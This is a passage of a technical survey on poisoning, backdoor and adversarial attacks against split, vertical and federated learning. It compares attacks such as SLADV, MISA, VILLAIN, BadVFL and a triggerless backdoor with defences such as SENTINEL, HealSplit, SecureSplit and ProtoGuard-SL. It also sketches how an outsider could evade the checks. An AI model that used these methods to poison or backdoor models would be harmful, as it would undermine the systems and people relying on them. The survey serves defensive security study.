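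Huang and colleagues study an attack at the same stage by a dishonest company that sells predictions based partly on its own data. The company behaves honestly during training, then trains a substitute for the buyer's part of the model and uses it to find small changes to its own data and model that lead to wrong predictions. The attack lowered the buyer's accuracy by an average of 34.49 percentage points, and existing checks on the embeddings did little better than guessing at detecting it. Huang and colleagues argue that attacks during training are easier to detect because the attacker must keep altering messages for a long time.

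An earlier attack, SLADV, combines the two stages. *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a dishonest server carries it out in U-shaped split learning. During training, the server uses its own photos to build a stand-in for the client's first layers. It also adds a term to the gradient it returns, which pulls the client's activations towards the stand-in's. After training, it delivers its layers to the clients, who assemble and use the complete model.

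The attacker then joins the stand-in to its copy of the server's layers. It uses this partial model to find changes to a photo that make the middle layers respond very differently, and submits the changed photo to the complete model. The attack alters an input at this stage, so it works even though no representations cross the network.

Fan and colleagues tested SLADV on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, giving the server 4,096 unlabelled photos. When the server altered the gradient it returned, the changed photos lowered the model's accuracy by 28 to 35 percentage points, depending on where the server's photos came from. When it returned the gradient unaltered, the drop was 11 to 15 points. Altering the gradient lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by only two or three points, so the clients would have had little reason to suspect anything.

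Each value in a photo could change by up to 0.3. If the colour values ran from 0 to 1, a person would easily notice such changes, so the attack suits an automated system better than one where people look at the photos.

### When results about dishonest participants apply to outsiders

A result about a dishonest participant also applies to an on-path attacker if the attacker can alter the same messages and compute the same false values from what it can read, look up or guess. Altering the messages is often easy on unprotected links, because the attacker can replace them in both directions. Computing the false values is harder, because the attacker may have no labels, training data or weights.

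The crudest attacks don't require working out how an altered message changes the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues list several for dishonest workers, who can send constants or random numbers, scale the real values, flip signs, add noise or resend old messages. An outsider can do all of this with the intercepted message alone.

Wan and colleagues' attack on split federated learning needs more. To make a false activation, the dishonest clients take the average activation for the same class and combine it with the true one:

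false value = 0.05 × true value + 0.95 × class average − 1.5 × standard deviation

If the true value is 0.50, the class average 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.10, the result is 0.255. This is below the class average but still within the range that honest clients might send. An outsider could work out the class averages by eavesdropping if the labels are sent with the activations. In U-shaped split learning, clients keep the labels, so the outsider would have to infer them first.

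The same clients also upload false versions of their own layers, designed to be no further from the honest versions than the honest versions are from each other. An outsider who can read all the uploads would know the honest layers exactly. With 20 dishonest clients out of 100, false activations alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points, while false activations and false layers together lowered it by 15.2 to 37.9 points. The larger drop should therefore not be attributed to an outsider who can reach only the activations.

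Planting a backdoor usually requires more knowledge than causing general damage to the model. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) assumes a server that has all the labels, knows the design of the client's layers and holds a dataset as large as a client's and from the same distribution. The server can change the client's layers only through the gradient it returns. An outsider can also alter that gradient, but lacks the copy of the server's layers needed to compute a useful false one. Khan and Michalas describe two attacks that require less knowledge. VILLAIN lets a dishonest client plant a backdoor without knowing the labels. AdvUSL, a targeted poisoning attack on U-shaped split learning, trains a small substitute model with a limited amount of labelled data.

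The table below applies the two conditions to the main attacks. Only Yao and colleagues tested an outside attacker. The other entries in the table follow from what each attack requires.

| Attack | Attacker in the experiment | Knowledge needed | Available to an outsider on unprotected links? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants, noise, flipped signs, old values (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | Worker | The message itself | Yes |
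| Shifted activations (Wan and colleagues) | Clients | Labels and class averages | Yes, if labels are sent |
| False client layers (Wan and colleagues) | Clients | Honest clients' layers | Yes, if the uploads are readable |
| Altered embeddings during use (Yao and colleagues) | Outsider | Many predictions for the same record | Yes, if the server allows repeats |
| Altered data and model during use (Huang and colleagues) | Data owner | Its own data and model, labelled records, a substitute for the buyer's model | Mostly not |
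| SLADV (Fan and colleagues) | Server | Server's layers, client's activations, unlabelled photos | Only if the outsider reads the server's layers at delivery |

When a dishonest client sends a false activation, the server returns the resulting bad gradient to that client, which can ignore it. An honest client whose activation an outsider has altered will apply the bad gradient, so the outsider could do more harm to the client's half of the model than the experiments measured.

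An outsider can also affect more clients than the experiments allow for. Park and colleagues' defence assumes that at most N clients are dishonest. The server divides the clients into N + 1 groups, trains a separate copy of the model with each and keeps the copy with the lowest loss on a shared set of examples. At least one group must be entirely honest, so one good copy should survive. An attacker next to the server can alter every group's messages, so no group is safe. Dolatabadi and colleagues' detection method similarly assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are dishonest.

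Finally, an outsider may be able to join as a participant. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) mentions that a malicious client in split learning can pose as an additional client and carry out its poisoning under that identity. If the server accepts anyone who connects, an outsider can do the same. The outsider then receives gradients for its own data and, where clients share their layers, a copy of those layers. In such a system, results about dishonest clients apply directly to outsiders.

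## Assessing the risk that training fails

To measure untargeted damage, researchers train the same model with and without an attack and compare the accuracy or loss. Most also measure how much of the damage a content check prevents by testing whether the numbers in a message resemble what an honest participant would send. The results range from no measurable harm to a model that does no better than guessing, depending largely on which messages the attacker alters. Nearly all of the attackers in these studies are dishonest participants rather than outsiders on the network.

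### The dispute over split federated learning

In 2022, *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* argued that split federated learning is harder to poison than federated learning. Clients upload only their own part of the model, and an attacker who controls fewer weights has less room to hide a harmful change.

In the experiments, 20 of the 100 clients were dishonest and knew the honest clients' updates. They took the average update and subtracted the largest multiple of the standard deviation that would get past the server's defence. An outsider who could read and replace the uploads, and who knew the defence, could do the same.

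The defences replaced the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9 for the same weight. The average is 2, but the median, or middle value, is 0.3. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end here also gives 0.3.

This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attack cost two image networks on CIFAR-10 when the server used a trimmed mean:

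| Arrangement | AlexNet | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | 49.3 | 47.0 |
| Split federated, shallow cut | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| Split federated, middle cut | 29.4 | 40.9 |
| Split federated, deep cut | 41.4 | 46.0 |

The paper's main result, a fivefold reduction in damage, holds for AlexNet with a shallow cut, but most of the advantage disappears with a deep cut. Operators face a trade-off because Zaland and colleagues found that a deeper cut hides clients' images better.

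The 2022 attack changed only weights, and the paper suggested altering activations as a next step. Wan and colleagues did this in 2023 with MISA, which combines false activations with false client layers. The false activations did little harm by themselves. With the median as the defence, false layers alone reduced accuracy by 22.7 points, and adding false activations increased the drop to 37.9 points. With a trimmed mean, false layers alone reduced accuracy by 30.0 points, and adding false activations increased the drop by only three points.

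An attack can cause only a small drop in accuracy and still leave the model performing poorly. MISA reduced accuracy least, by 15.2 points, against Krum, a defence that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. But the model was still less accurate under attack with Krum (36.9%) than with the trimmed mean (40.8%), because Krum had already reduced accuracy to 52.1% without any attack, compared with 73.8% for the trimmed mean.

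*Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) introduced the name "smash poisoning" for altering activations. It tested this attack on four datasets, both alone and combined with false training data, labels or weights. The attackers were again dishonest clients. Most of the attacks disrupted models that had already converged or reduced accuracy even after the attack had stopped, so recovery may also require restoring an earlier copy of the model. The paper's examples of such attacks are false weights, with or without altered activations, and false labels with altered activations. Altered activations alone are not among the examples, which fits the modest effect in MISA.

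The 2024 study also found that the number of clients, the size of the representation and how the model is split affect robustness. It proposed a filter that removes malicious activations, but concluded that completely eliminating the effects of poisoning was still difficult.

The claims that split federated learning is robust and that altered activations alone make it collapse are both too broad. An outside attacker's chance of making training fail depends largely on whether the clients' weight uploads are also exposed.

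### Replacing suspicious activations

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) describes a defence that checks individual activations and replaces suspicious ones. The server links two activations only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. Poisoned activations tend to lie close together but far from honest ones, so they form clusters with few links to the rest. The server scores each activation with a version of PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. It rejects activations that score below a threshold, which it recalculates from the distribution of scores.

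To replace activations that failed the check, the server trains one network to generate substitutes and another to distinguish them from activations that passed. A third network, the "student", classifies the substitutes. It learns from two other networks, one trained on clean patterns and one trained to recognise signs of poisoning. The server uses a substitute only if the student assigns it the right label with high confidence.

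Xie and Lyu tested the defence by training ResNet-18 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten clients, two of them dishonest. They compared it with ten other methods. The table gives the final accuracy for some of them, in per cent. DnC is a defence that looks for outliers along the directions in which updates vary most.

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Krum | DnC | HealSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
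| None | 96.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 97.3 | 97.2 |
| Altered activations | 96.9 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| Altered inputs | 10.1 | 46.4 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 96.9 |
| Both | 9.2 | 11.5 | 70.5 | 76.3 | 93.9 |

Altering only the activations did not reduce accuracy with plain averaging, but it reduced accuracy by about 25 points when the operator used the median or Krum as a defence.

The collapse under the combined attack comes almost entirely from the altered inputs, which by themselves reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to 10.1%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. This result doesn't apply directly to an outsider, because a dishonest client that alters its inputs also trains its own layers on them, while an outsider can change only what an honest client sends and receives.

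On MNIST, HealSplit had the highest accuracy under every attack except altered activations alone, where plain averaging was slightly more accurate. It reached 92.4% when the attackers combined altered activations with false weights, and 93.9% when they combined them with false labels. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and on CIFAR-10 HealSplit reached only 53.9% under the combined attack on inputs and activations.

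Xie and Lyu also tried an attacker who knows the defence and shapes the poisoned activations so that their scores resemble those of clean ones. Accuracy dropped noticeably but stayed above that of the strongest competing defence. Poisoned activations that pass the check do further damage because the server uses them to train the network that makes the substitutes. An outsider next to the server could alter every activation, leaving the server no clean ones to compare against or learn from.

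### Damage in pipeline training

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL, a content check for pipeline training, on a Llama-3 language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model ran on 128 workers, in 16 stages of eight. Workers at the same stage held the same layers but processed different batches. Two workers at each stage were dishonest, except at the first stage and the last two, where all were honest. Only a quarter of the dishonest workers attacked at the same time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, with no attacks in the first 1,000.

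The loss in these experiments is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Without an attack, the loss on validation text was about 3.82. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among about 46 equally likely tokens, since e^3.82 ≈ 46.

When the attackers sent zeros instead of activations, the loss rose to 11.76. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary has the same loss, so the model had become useless. Flipping the sign of every activation did much less damage, raising the loss to 4.11, which is equivalent to choosing among about 61 equally likely tokens.

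### How SENTINEL checks messages

SENTINEL places trusted computers, the verifiers, between the stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × average over the current workers

If the old average for some value is 0.40 and the average across current workers is 0.50, the new average is 0.41. Gradients have a separate running average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The average follows the gradual changes in activations from honest workers during training, but a single strange batch barely moves it.

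The verifier compares each worker's message with the running average in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference between the two sets of values.
- The squared difference after rescaling both sets to the same average and spread.
- The share of values whose sign differs from the sign of the average.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto random directions and measures how far one would have to shift to match the other.

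Each measure has its own threshold, which the verifier calculates from the distances of honest messages over the previous 100 steps. Suppose the median distance is 0.12 and the middle half of the distances lies between 0.10 and 0.14, a range of 0.04. With a multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any message whose distance differs from the median by at least 0.06 (1.5 × 0.04), which means distances of 0.06 or less and 0.18 or more. It adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare.

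Failing any one of the four tests counts as a violation. The verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a message is about 100 times over the threshold. A run of 100 clean steps cancels one violation.

When a verifier flags an activation, it notifies the verifiers at later stages so that they don't attribute the effects to honest workers. During the backward pass, it sends the affected workers the running average of the gradient instead of the real gradient.

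This table gives the final loss with and without SENTINEL:

| What the attackers sent | Activations, no check | Activations, SENTINEL | Gradients, no check | Gradients, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Random numbers | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| True values with every sign flipped | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
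| True values with 1% of signs flipped | 4.67 | 3.83 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| True values plus noise | 3.89 | 3.83 | 10.81 | 3.83 |
| Noise within the usual range of values | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

An outsider could carry out any of these attacks on unprotected links. When no check was in place, replaying old values was among the most damaging attacks on both activations and gradients.

Flipping the signs of a random 1% of the activations did more harm than flipping all of them. This may be because later layers can partly adapt to a constant change, but not to one that varies from message to message.

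The verifiers did best with all four measures. In a test with a mixture of attacks, the loss was 3.83 when they used the full set and between 3.88 and 10.27 when they used only one. Comparing workers with the running average also helped. When the verifiers used only the current average, a replay attack on activations raised the loss to 6.25.

### What SENTINEL missed

On this dataset, SENTINEL did not detect flipped gradient signs, whether the attackers flipped 1%, 10%, 30% or all of them. Training did not fail, but the model was worse, with a final loss between 3.89 and 3.99. At the upper end, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 54 equally likely tokens instead of 46.

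Sign flips are harder to notice in gradients than in activations, probably because gradients vary around zero. Suppose an activation is 0.50 and its running average is 0.45. Flipping the activation's sign increases its distance from the average from 0.05 to 0.95, which is easy to notice. If a gradient is 0.002 and its running average is 0, the distance is 0.002 both before and after the flip.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that, if fewer than half of the workers at each stage are dishonest and the threshold is fixed, training under undetected attacks ends up near a point where the gradient is zero. How near depends on the threshold. A stricter threshold reduces the damage that undetected attacks can do, but it causes more false alarms.

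The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Its proof shows that a sufficiently small change escapes detection, then wrongly treats that size as the largest change that can escape. Flipping every sign in a gradient changes it by twice its length, and SENTINEL did not detect this change. The bound also grows with the sensitivity of the later stages. If each of ten later stages could double a change, the factor would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so even a strict threshold might allow considerable damage.

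The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, SENTINEL generally caught the attacks that raised the loss most.

### Larger tests and false accusations

SENTINEL also worked when three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious and used different attacks. It detected 92% of them, and the loss was 3.83. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 176 workers, SENTINEL detected only 69%, but the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. It also detected an attacker who knew the method and imitated the running average while drifting away from it.

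False positives were sometimes a bigger problem. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and replayed activations, SENTINEL detected every attacker, but more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest. False positives also increased once more than 60% of the dishonest workers attacked together. An outsider who controls many links could easily coordinate such an attack.

A simpler defence is to have a second worker repeat each calculation, as Lu and colleagues proposed. Dolatabadi and colleagues say this catches every attack, but it halves the training speed because half of the workers only check the others' work.

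All messages between stages pass through SENTINEL's verifiers, which can read and replace any message. Anyone who took over a verifier would have the access an on-path attacker wants and could alter the training at will. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore assume that the organisation running the training controls the verifiers, and they leave the authentication of volunteer verifiers to future work.

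The links to and from the verifiers need protection as well. If an outsider alters a message after the check, that verifier can't detect the change. If the outsider alters it before the check, the verifier attributes the change to the worker that sent the message, and five such messages can get an honest worker banned.

Another rule could help an outsider directly. When a verifier flags more than half of the workers at a stage, it treats the change as a natural shift in the data, lets training continue without countermeasures, and updates its running average with the new values. This makes sense if most workers are honest and their messages arrive intact. But an outsider who altered the messages of five of the eight workers could trigger the rule and prevent countermeasures. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test this attack.

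### An outsider who adds noise

In *Thermo-FL* (2026), Shrestha, Sharif and colleagues do test an outsider. Their system fine-tunes a language model by federated learning on small devices, which do less work as they heat up. The devices exchange changes to a small set of added weights, so the experiment involves no representations. The on-path attacker intercepts a client's update and adds random noise:

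received update = true update + noise

The test used two small Nvidia Jetson computers as clients and a laptop as the server to train a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems for 200 rounds. With plain averaging, the final model answered 23.28% of the test problems correctly without an attack and none with the noise. Thermo-FL scored 24.64% without an attack and 18.65% with the noise. When Shrestha and colleagues switched off Thermo-FL's content check, TERRA, its score also fell to zero.

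TERRA works in four steps:

1. It rejects updates that are unusually long compared with the others in the same round.
2. It rejects updates that point away from the running average of earlier accepted updates.
3. It cuts off extreme individual values in the updates that remain.
4. It averages each value over only the clients that sent it, since hot devices send fewer values.

With two clients, the first step can do very little. Its limit on update length is the median length plus a multiple of the typical distance from the median. The multiple was 2.5 in a larger simulation of the same system. If the two updates have lengths 1 and 9, the median is 5 and each is 4 away from it, so the limit is 5 + 2.5 × 4 = 15. The longer update passes, as it would at any length, because two updates are always equally far from their median. If the two-client test also used 2.5, any protection in it must have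 come from the later steps.

In the simulation, the original model answered 27.44% of the problems correctly before any fine-tuning, compared with 24.64% after it. The small devices used a compressed version of the model, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are hardly evidence that the model learned much. The test mainly shows that TERRA kept the noise from ruining the model.

The larger simulation had 80 clients, a fifth of them dishonest, and no outside attacker. Under a mixture of attacks, Thermo-FL answered 72.1% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 58.1% for plain averaging. On the mathematics problems it scored 31.7%, slightly below the 33.1% for an ordinary median.

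Random noise is also a mild attack for someone who controls the connection. An on-path attacker could replace an update completely, replay an old one, or alter the weights that the server sends back. Thermo-FL's result is therefore evidence about corrupted uploads, but it offers little evidence about an outsider who chooses the changes carefully.

### Why a system needs both kinds of protection

Robust averaging and an authenticated connection address different parts of this threat. If an attacker changes a value from 0.010 to 0.012, and honest clients normally differ by more than that, a statistical check can't distinguish the change from normal variation. A connection that protects integrity rejects any altered message, however small the change, and doesn't require a model of honest values. This also works when the attacker sits next to the server and alters every client's messages, which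 would leave robust averaging without an honest majority.

A secure connection still delivers whatever a dishonest client sends, intact and with valid proof of its origin. Only a check on the content can limit that harm. Shrestha and colleagues therefore present TERRA as protection against corrupted updates that get past other defences, and state that it does not replace transport protection or client authentication.

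Checking updates at the server and protecting the integrity of the connection work better together. If the server finds a strange update that arrived over an unprotected connection, it can't determine whether the client or someone on the network is responsible. It may then exclude an honest hospital whose data the model needs, while the attacker goes on to alter another hospital's updates.

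## Assessing the risk of a hidden backdoor

A backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy intact, so an operator who monitors only accuracy can miss it. In split and vertical learning, the trigger can be a pattern in the representation a client sends, so inspecting the client's raw data might not reveal it either.

### How the server learns the pattern

Take an insurer that trains a model to approve or decline applicants, partly on embeddings from a company that makes fitness trackers. Suppose that one value in the tracker company's embedding, t, is 0 for every ordinary applicant. The insurer's half of the model multiplies t by a weight u and adds the result to the applicant's score, and a high score means approval. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no decision, the gradient for u is

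(p − y) × t

where p is the predicted probability of approval and y is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a declined one. Now the tracker company sends t = 3 for an approved applicant whose predicted probability is 0.6. The gradient is (0.6 − 1) × 3 = −1.2, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the insurer raises u by 0.12. Every further approved applicant with t = 3 raises it again.

Ordinary applicants have t = 0, so their gradient for u is zero and training on them never lowers u. Their scores also don't depend on u, so the model's accuracy on them stays the same. Suppose u eventually reaches 2. An applicant with a score of −4 has a predicted probability of 1.8%. If the tracker company sends t = 3 for that applicant, the score becomes −4 + 2 × 3 = 2 and the probability rises to 88%.

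Real embeddings rarely contain a value that is always 0, but a pattern across several values works the same way if unaltered records seldom produce it. A backdoor also requires few altered records. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) altered 1% of the training embeddings in most of its experiments.

The link forms only if the pattern appears mainly with one answer, because declined applicants with t = 3 would push u down. In vertical learning the insurer doesn't share the labels, so an attacker has to work out which records already have the answer it wants.

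### VILLAIN and BadVFL

In two attacks from 2023, the dishonest party holds features but no labels, unlike in attacks that plant a backdoor through returned gradients.

In VILLAIN, the attacker starts with at least one record it knows has the target label. It uses the gradients the server returns to find more such records, then adds a fixed pattern to their embeddings. The attacker scales the pattern to how much the embedding values normally vary, which makes it less conspicuous. After training, the attacker adds the pattern to the embedding of any record whose prediction it wants to change.

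In BadVFL, the attacker infers labels with the help of a small labelled dataset and then changes the raw features that influence the model most. The party's own network turns these into embeddings that lie closer to the target class. (A different attack from the same year is also named BadVFL, so results under that name are not always comparable.)

Dou and colleagues tested the VILLAIN and BadVFL attacks with four parties, one of them dishonest. VILLAIN succeeded on 76% of triggered CIFAR-10 photos and 92% of triggered MNIST digits, while the models classified 84% and 97% of ordinary images correctly. BadVFL succeeded on 47% of the triggered photos and 70% of the triggered digits.

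An on-path attacker could in principle mount VILLAIN on an unprotected link, since both the embeddings and the gradients cross it. The attacker would need to know the label of at least one record and which row of a message belongs to that record, and would need access to the link again at prediction time to add the pattern. The same attacker could not mount BadVFL as designed, because raw features never leave the party that owns them. Researchers have tested both attacks only with a dishonest party as the attacker.

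### Replacing embeddings without a trigger

In vertical learning, every party must send an embedding for each prediction, which gives a dishonest party a simpler way to attack. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "triggerless" backdoor attack in which the attacker behaves honestly throughout training and only records its own embeddings. This hardly fits the usual definition of a backdoor, because the attacker plants nothing in the model.

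Embeddings of records with the same label tend to form clusters. With one labelled example per class, the attacker can tell roughly which cluster belongs to which class. At prediction time, it replaces the embedding of a chosen record with the average embedding of the target class. It scales up this average to outweigh what the other parties send, then adds a little noise so that the replacements are not all identical.

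With four parties holding features, the triggerless attack succeeded on 85% to 94% of the records it altered in four image datasets, while VILLAIN and BadVFL never exceeded 12%. On Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks, with three such parties, all three attacks succeeded almost every time. The triggerless attack weakens when more parties take part, but on one image dataset it still succeeded 54% of the time with 32 parties. The attacker guessed labels poorly, getting only 21% right on CIFAR-10, but this mattered little because the attacker needs a usable average for the target class rather than the right label for every record.

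Checks during training cannot find this attack because nothing is wrong with the training messages. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a check at prediction time, in which the server replaces any embedding longer than the longest one the same party sent late in training. This works against enlarged embeddings if honest ones are similar to each other in length. The attack's success rate fell to 0.1% on MNIST and 7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but only to 36% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on the similar but larger CINIC-10. Embeddings of complicated photos vary more in length, so the limit is higher and more of the attacker's embeddings get through.

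Of the attacks on vertical learning, this one would suit an outsider best. The tested attacker used its own network to compute embeddings for its labelled examples. An outsider could not do that, but if it had read the training messages, it could look up the embeddings of a few people whose outcomes it knew, provided it could match those people to rows. It would not need the thousands of repeated queries used in Yao and colleagues' attack, though nobody has tested the outsider's version.

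### Checking embeddings for a backdoor

Four defences try to stop backdoors of this kind. They inspect different things, and each needs a different majority to be honest.

SafeSplit (2025) is for U-shaped split learning with clients that train in turn. After each client's turn, the server examines how its own layers have changed, both in size and in direction, and goes back to an earlier copy if the change looks suspicious. Most clients must be honest, because their turns show the server what a normal change looks like. (A later system, ZORRO, has clients run a check themselves and prove that they did so.)

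VFLIP (2024) works at prediction time in vertical learning. The server trains a network to reconstruct one party's embedding from those of the others. If a party's embedding does not fit the rest, the server replaces it with a reconstruction. This method depends on the other parties being honest and on clean embeddings for training.

SecureSplit looks for unusual records among the joined embeddings in each training batch. The server first compresses every embedding to two numbers with a method that keeps neighbouring records close together, then expands these into a longer list in a way that exaggerates the differences. It takes the median of each value as the centre and finds the radius R of the smallest ball around it that contains half of the records. Finally it enlarges this radius to

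(1 + 1 / (1.5 + σ)) × R

where σ measures how widely the embeddings vary. If R is 2 and σ is 0.5, the limit is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the server drops every record further than 3 from the centre. When an attack spreads the embeddings out, σ grows and the server enlarges the radius less. Dou and colleagues assume that most records are clean, which is weaker than assuming that most clients are honest. A backdoor usually needs only a small share of the records, so the assumption is reasonable for a stealthy attack.

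*ProtoGuard-SL*, by Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), makes the comparison within each class. The server computes the median embedding of every class and measures how similar each record is to each median. A photo of a cat might typically be very similar to the cat median, fairly similar to the dog median and unlike the truck median. The server drops the records whose similarities differ most from what is usual for their label.

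With the default setting, this filter drops the 49 records that deviate most in a class of 100, even if nobody has altered any of them. It also works only if most records in each class are clean. If there are ten equally large classes, an attacker who alters 5% of all records can alter half of one class, and a median can then fail.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The first six rows come from tests by Dou and colleagues and the last four from tests by Shui and colleagues. "Before" means the model was under attack without a defence.

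| Defence | Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSplit | Client backdoor, U-shaped learning | 94 | 32 | 67 | 66 |
| SecureSplit | Client backdoor, U-shaped learning | 94 | 4 | 67 | 68 |
| VFLIP | VILLAIN | 76 | 17 | 84 | 76 |
| SecureSplit | VILLAIN | 76 | 6 | 84 | 85 |
| VFLIP | BadVFL | 47 | 13 | 80 | 76 |
| SecureSplit | BadVFL | 47 | 4 | 80 | 85 |
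| VFLIP | VILLAIN | 92 | 35 | 80 | 65 |
| ProtoGuard-SL | VILLAIN | 92 | 6 | 80 | 83 |
| VFLIP | BadVFL | 89 | 28 | 79 | 66 |
| ProtoGuard-SL | BadVFL | 89 | 3 | 79 | 84 |

SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL look excellent in these tests, but their own developers ran them, and the figures for SafeSplit and VFLIP come from competitors. The rise in accuracy is relative to a model under attack, so it doesn't show that either filter would improve one that isn't under attack.

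Dou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows SecureSplit and searches for the strongest pattern that stays inside the radius. The attack succeeded on 8% of triggered photos when one party in four was dishonest, and on 14% when three in eight were.

If an outsider altered a few rows of an honest party's messages, the server would receive the same kind of data as in these tests, so the filters should work about as well. Neither filter would stop the triggerless attack, because both work only during training. ProtoGuard-SL also needs the labels, which the server does not have at prediction time. VFLIP does run at prediction time, but Liu and colleagues did not test their attack against it.

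### The gap between research and practice

Without a backdoor defence, VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 92% in Shui and colleagues' tests, 76% in Dou and colleagues' and 8% in Liu and colleagues'. In August 2026, a fourth group measured 10%, which is no better than chance with ten classes. The groups used different networks, numbers of parties and training settings, so a single published success rate is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on another system.

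*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks and eight defences under the same conditions. Most earlier work split each picture in an ordinary image dataset among simulated parties. Zhao and colleagues added five datasets whose features come from naturally separate sources, such as different sensors.

This table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the possible target answers. For comparison, the third column shows the same average for a useless model that gives every record the same answer.

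| Dataset | Possible answers | One answer to everything | VILLAIN | BadVFL | Best of the nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 92 |
| Satellite | 4 | 25 | 15 | 8 | 100 |
| KUHAR | 18 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 72 |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 99 |
| Vehicle | 3 | 33 | 41 | 37 | 96 |
| NUS-WIDE | 2 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 100 |

The two attacks from 2023 barely worked. VILLAIN was also not stealthy on KUHAR, a dataset of human movements, where it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs from 63% to 12%. Other attacks were erratic. One went from 100% success to 0% within two passes through the data and was back at 100% two passes later, so its published result could depend on when training stopped.

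But the last column shows that at least one attack succeeded most of the time on every dataset. The highest success rates came from BackSplitVFL and LMP, which change embeddings directly and need several labelled records of the target class. An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so the highest rate is more relevant than the average.

Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no existing attack is feasible in practice. They argue that the party with the labels has no obligation to tell the others what the model predicts, how many possible answers there are or which records have which answer, and all nine attacks need some of this information. Liu and colleagues disagree. They think parties who agree to train a model together normally share a few examples first, so it is realistic for an attacker to have a small labelled set.

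Both can be right about different systems. A tracker company that sells data to an insurer can probably guess the purpose, and some of its staff may know the outcome of their own insurance applications. A company that supplies features to an anonymous buyer may not know what they are for. It is sensible to treat the secrecy of the task as some protection, but a leaked contract or a few known outcomes could remove it.

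An outsider usually knows less about the task than a party does. But if labels or predictions cross the link, as they do in basic split learning and in the system that Yao and colleagues attacked, the outsider can read what Zhao and colleagues assume a party can't know. On the Satellite data, attacks on embeddings, which an on-path attacker can reach, also worked better than attacks on raw features, whether the attacker was one of two parties or one of sixteen.

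The study also tested a simple score based on how unusual each embedding was. When an attack worked well, the score separated altered embeddings from honest ones almost perfectly, but when an attack mostly failed, it did only somewhat better than chance. The server could calculate a version of this score without labels, so it could be useful at prediction time. Zhao and colleagues proposed the score as a measure of stealth and did not test it as a complete defence.

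The defences they did test were disappointing, since lowering the attacks' success rate is of little use if the model no longer works. Averaged over the attacks, VFLIP reduced the success rate on the Vehicle data from 74% to 34%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 22%. On NUS-WIDE, which has two possible answers, the success rate fell from 83% to exactly 50%, the rate for a model that gives the same answer to every input.

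A defence can stop the model from giving the attacker's chosen answer without restoring the correct one. With VFLMonitor, another defence that works at prediction time, the attack's success rate on Vehicle fell to 29%, but the model answered only 32% of the attacked records correctly. The study did not include SecureSplit or ProtoGuard-SL, so their results on naturally divided data remain unknown.

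### Backdoors through shared prototypes

Prototype sharing resists ordinary backdoors fairly well. In *BAPFL*, Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) used MNIST to test a standard backdoor attack by dishonest clients. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in ordinary federated learning but only 10% to 20% of the time when clients shared prototypes.

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons why a backdoor is harder to plant through shared prototypes than through shared models. First, in federated learning, a poisoned average replaces the whole model at every honest client, whereas a poisoned prototype influences only the layers that produce representations. Each client trains its final layers, which choose the answer, on its own data. Second, some clients have no examples of the target class, so their models never learn to give that answer. The attack worked better when Zeng and colleagues gave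 every client such examples.

The BAPFL attack has two parts. Dishonest clients send prototypes that push the shared average away from the representations of triggered images. Honest clients train towards this average, so their representations of ordinary images also move away from those of triggered images. The attackers also adjust a separate trigger for each target class until images containing it produce representations close to that class's shared prototype.

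With 20 clients, two of them dishonest, BAPFL succeeded 87% of the time on MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10. An older attack that spreads pieces of a trigger over several clients succeeded 39% and 10% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary MNIST images was about the same under both attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it was 62% with BAPFL and 66% with the older attack.

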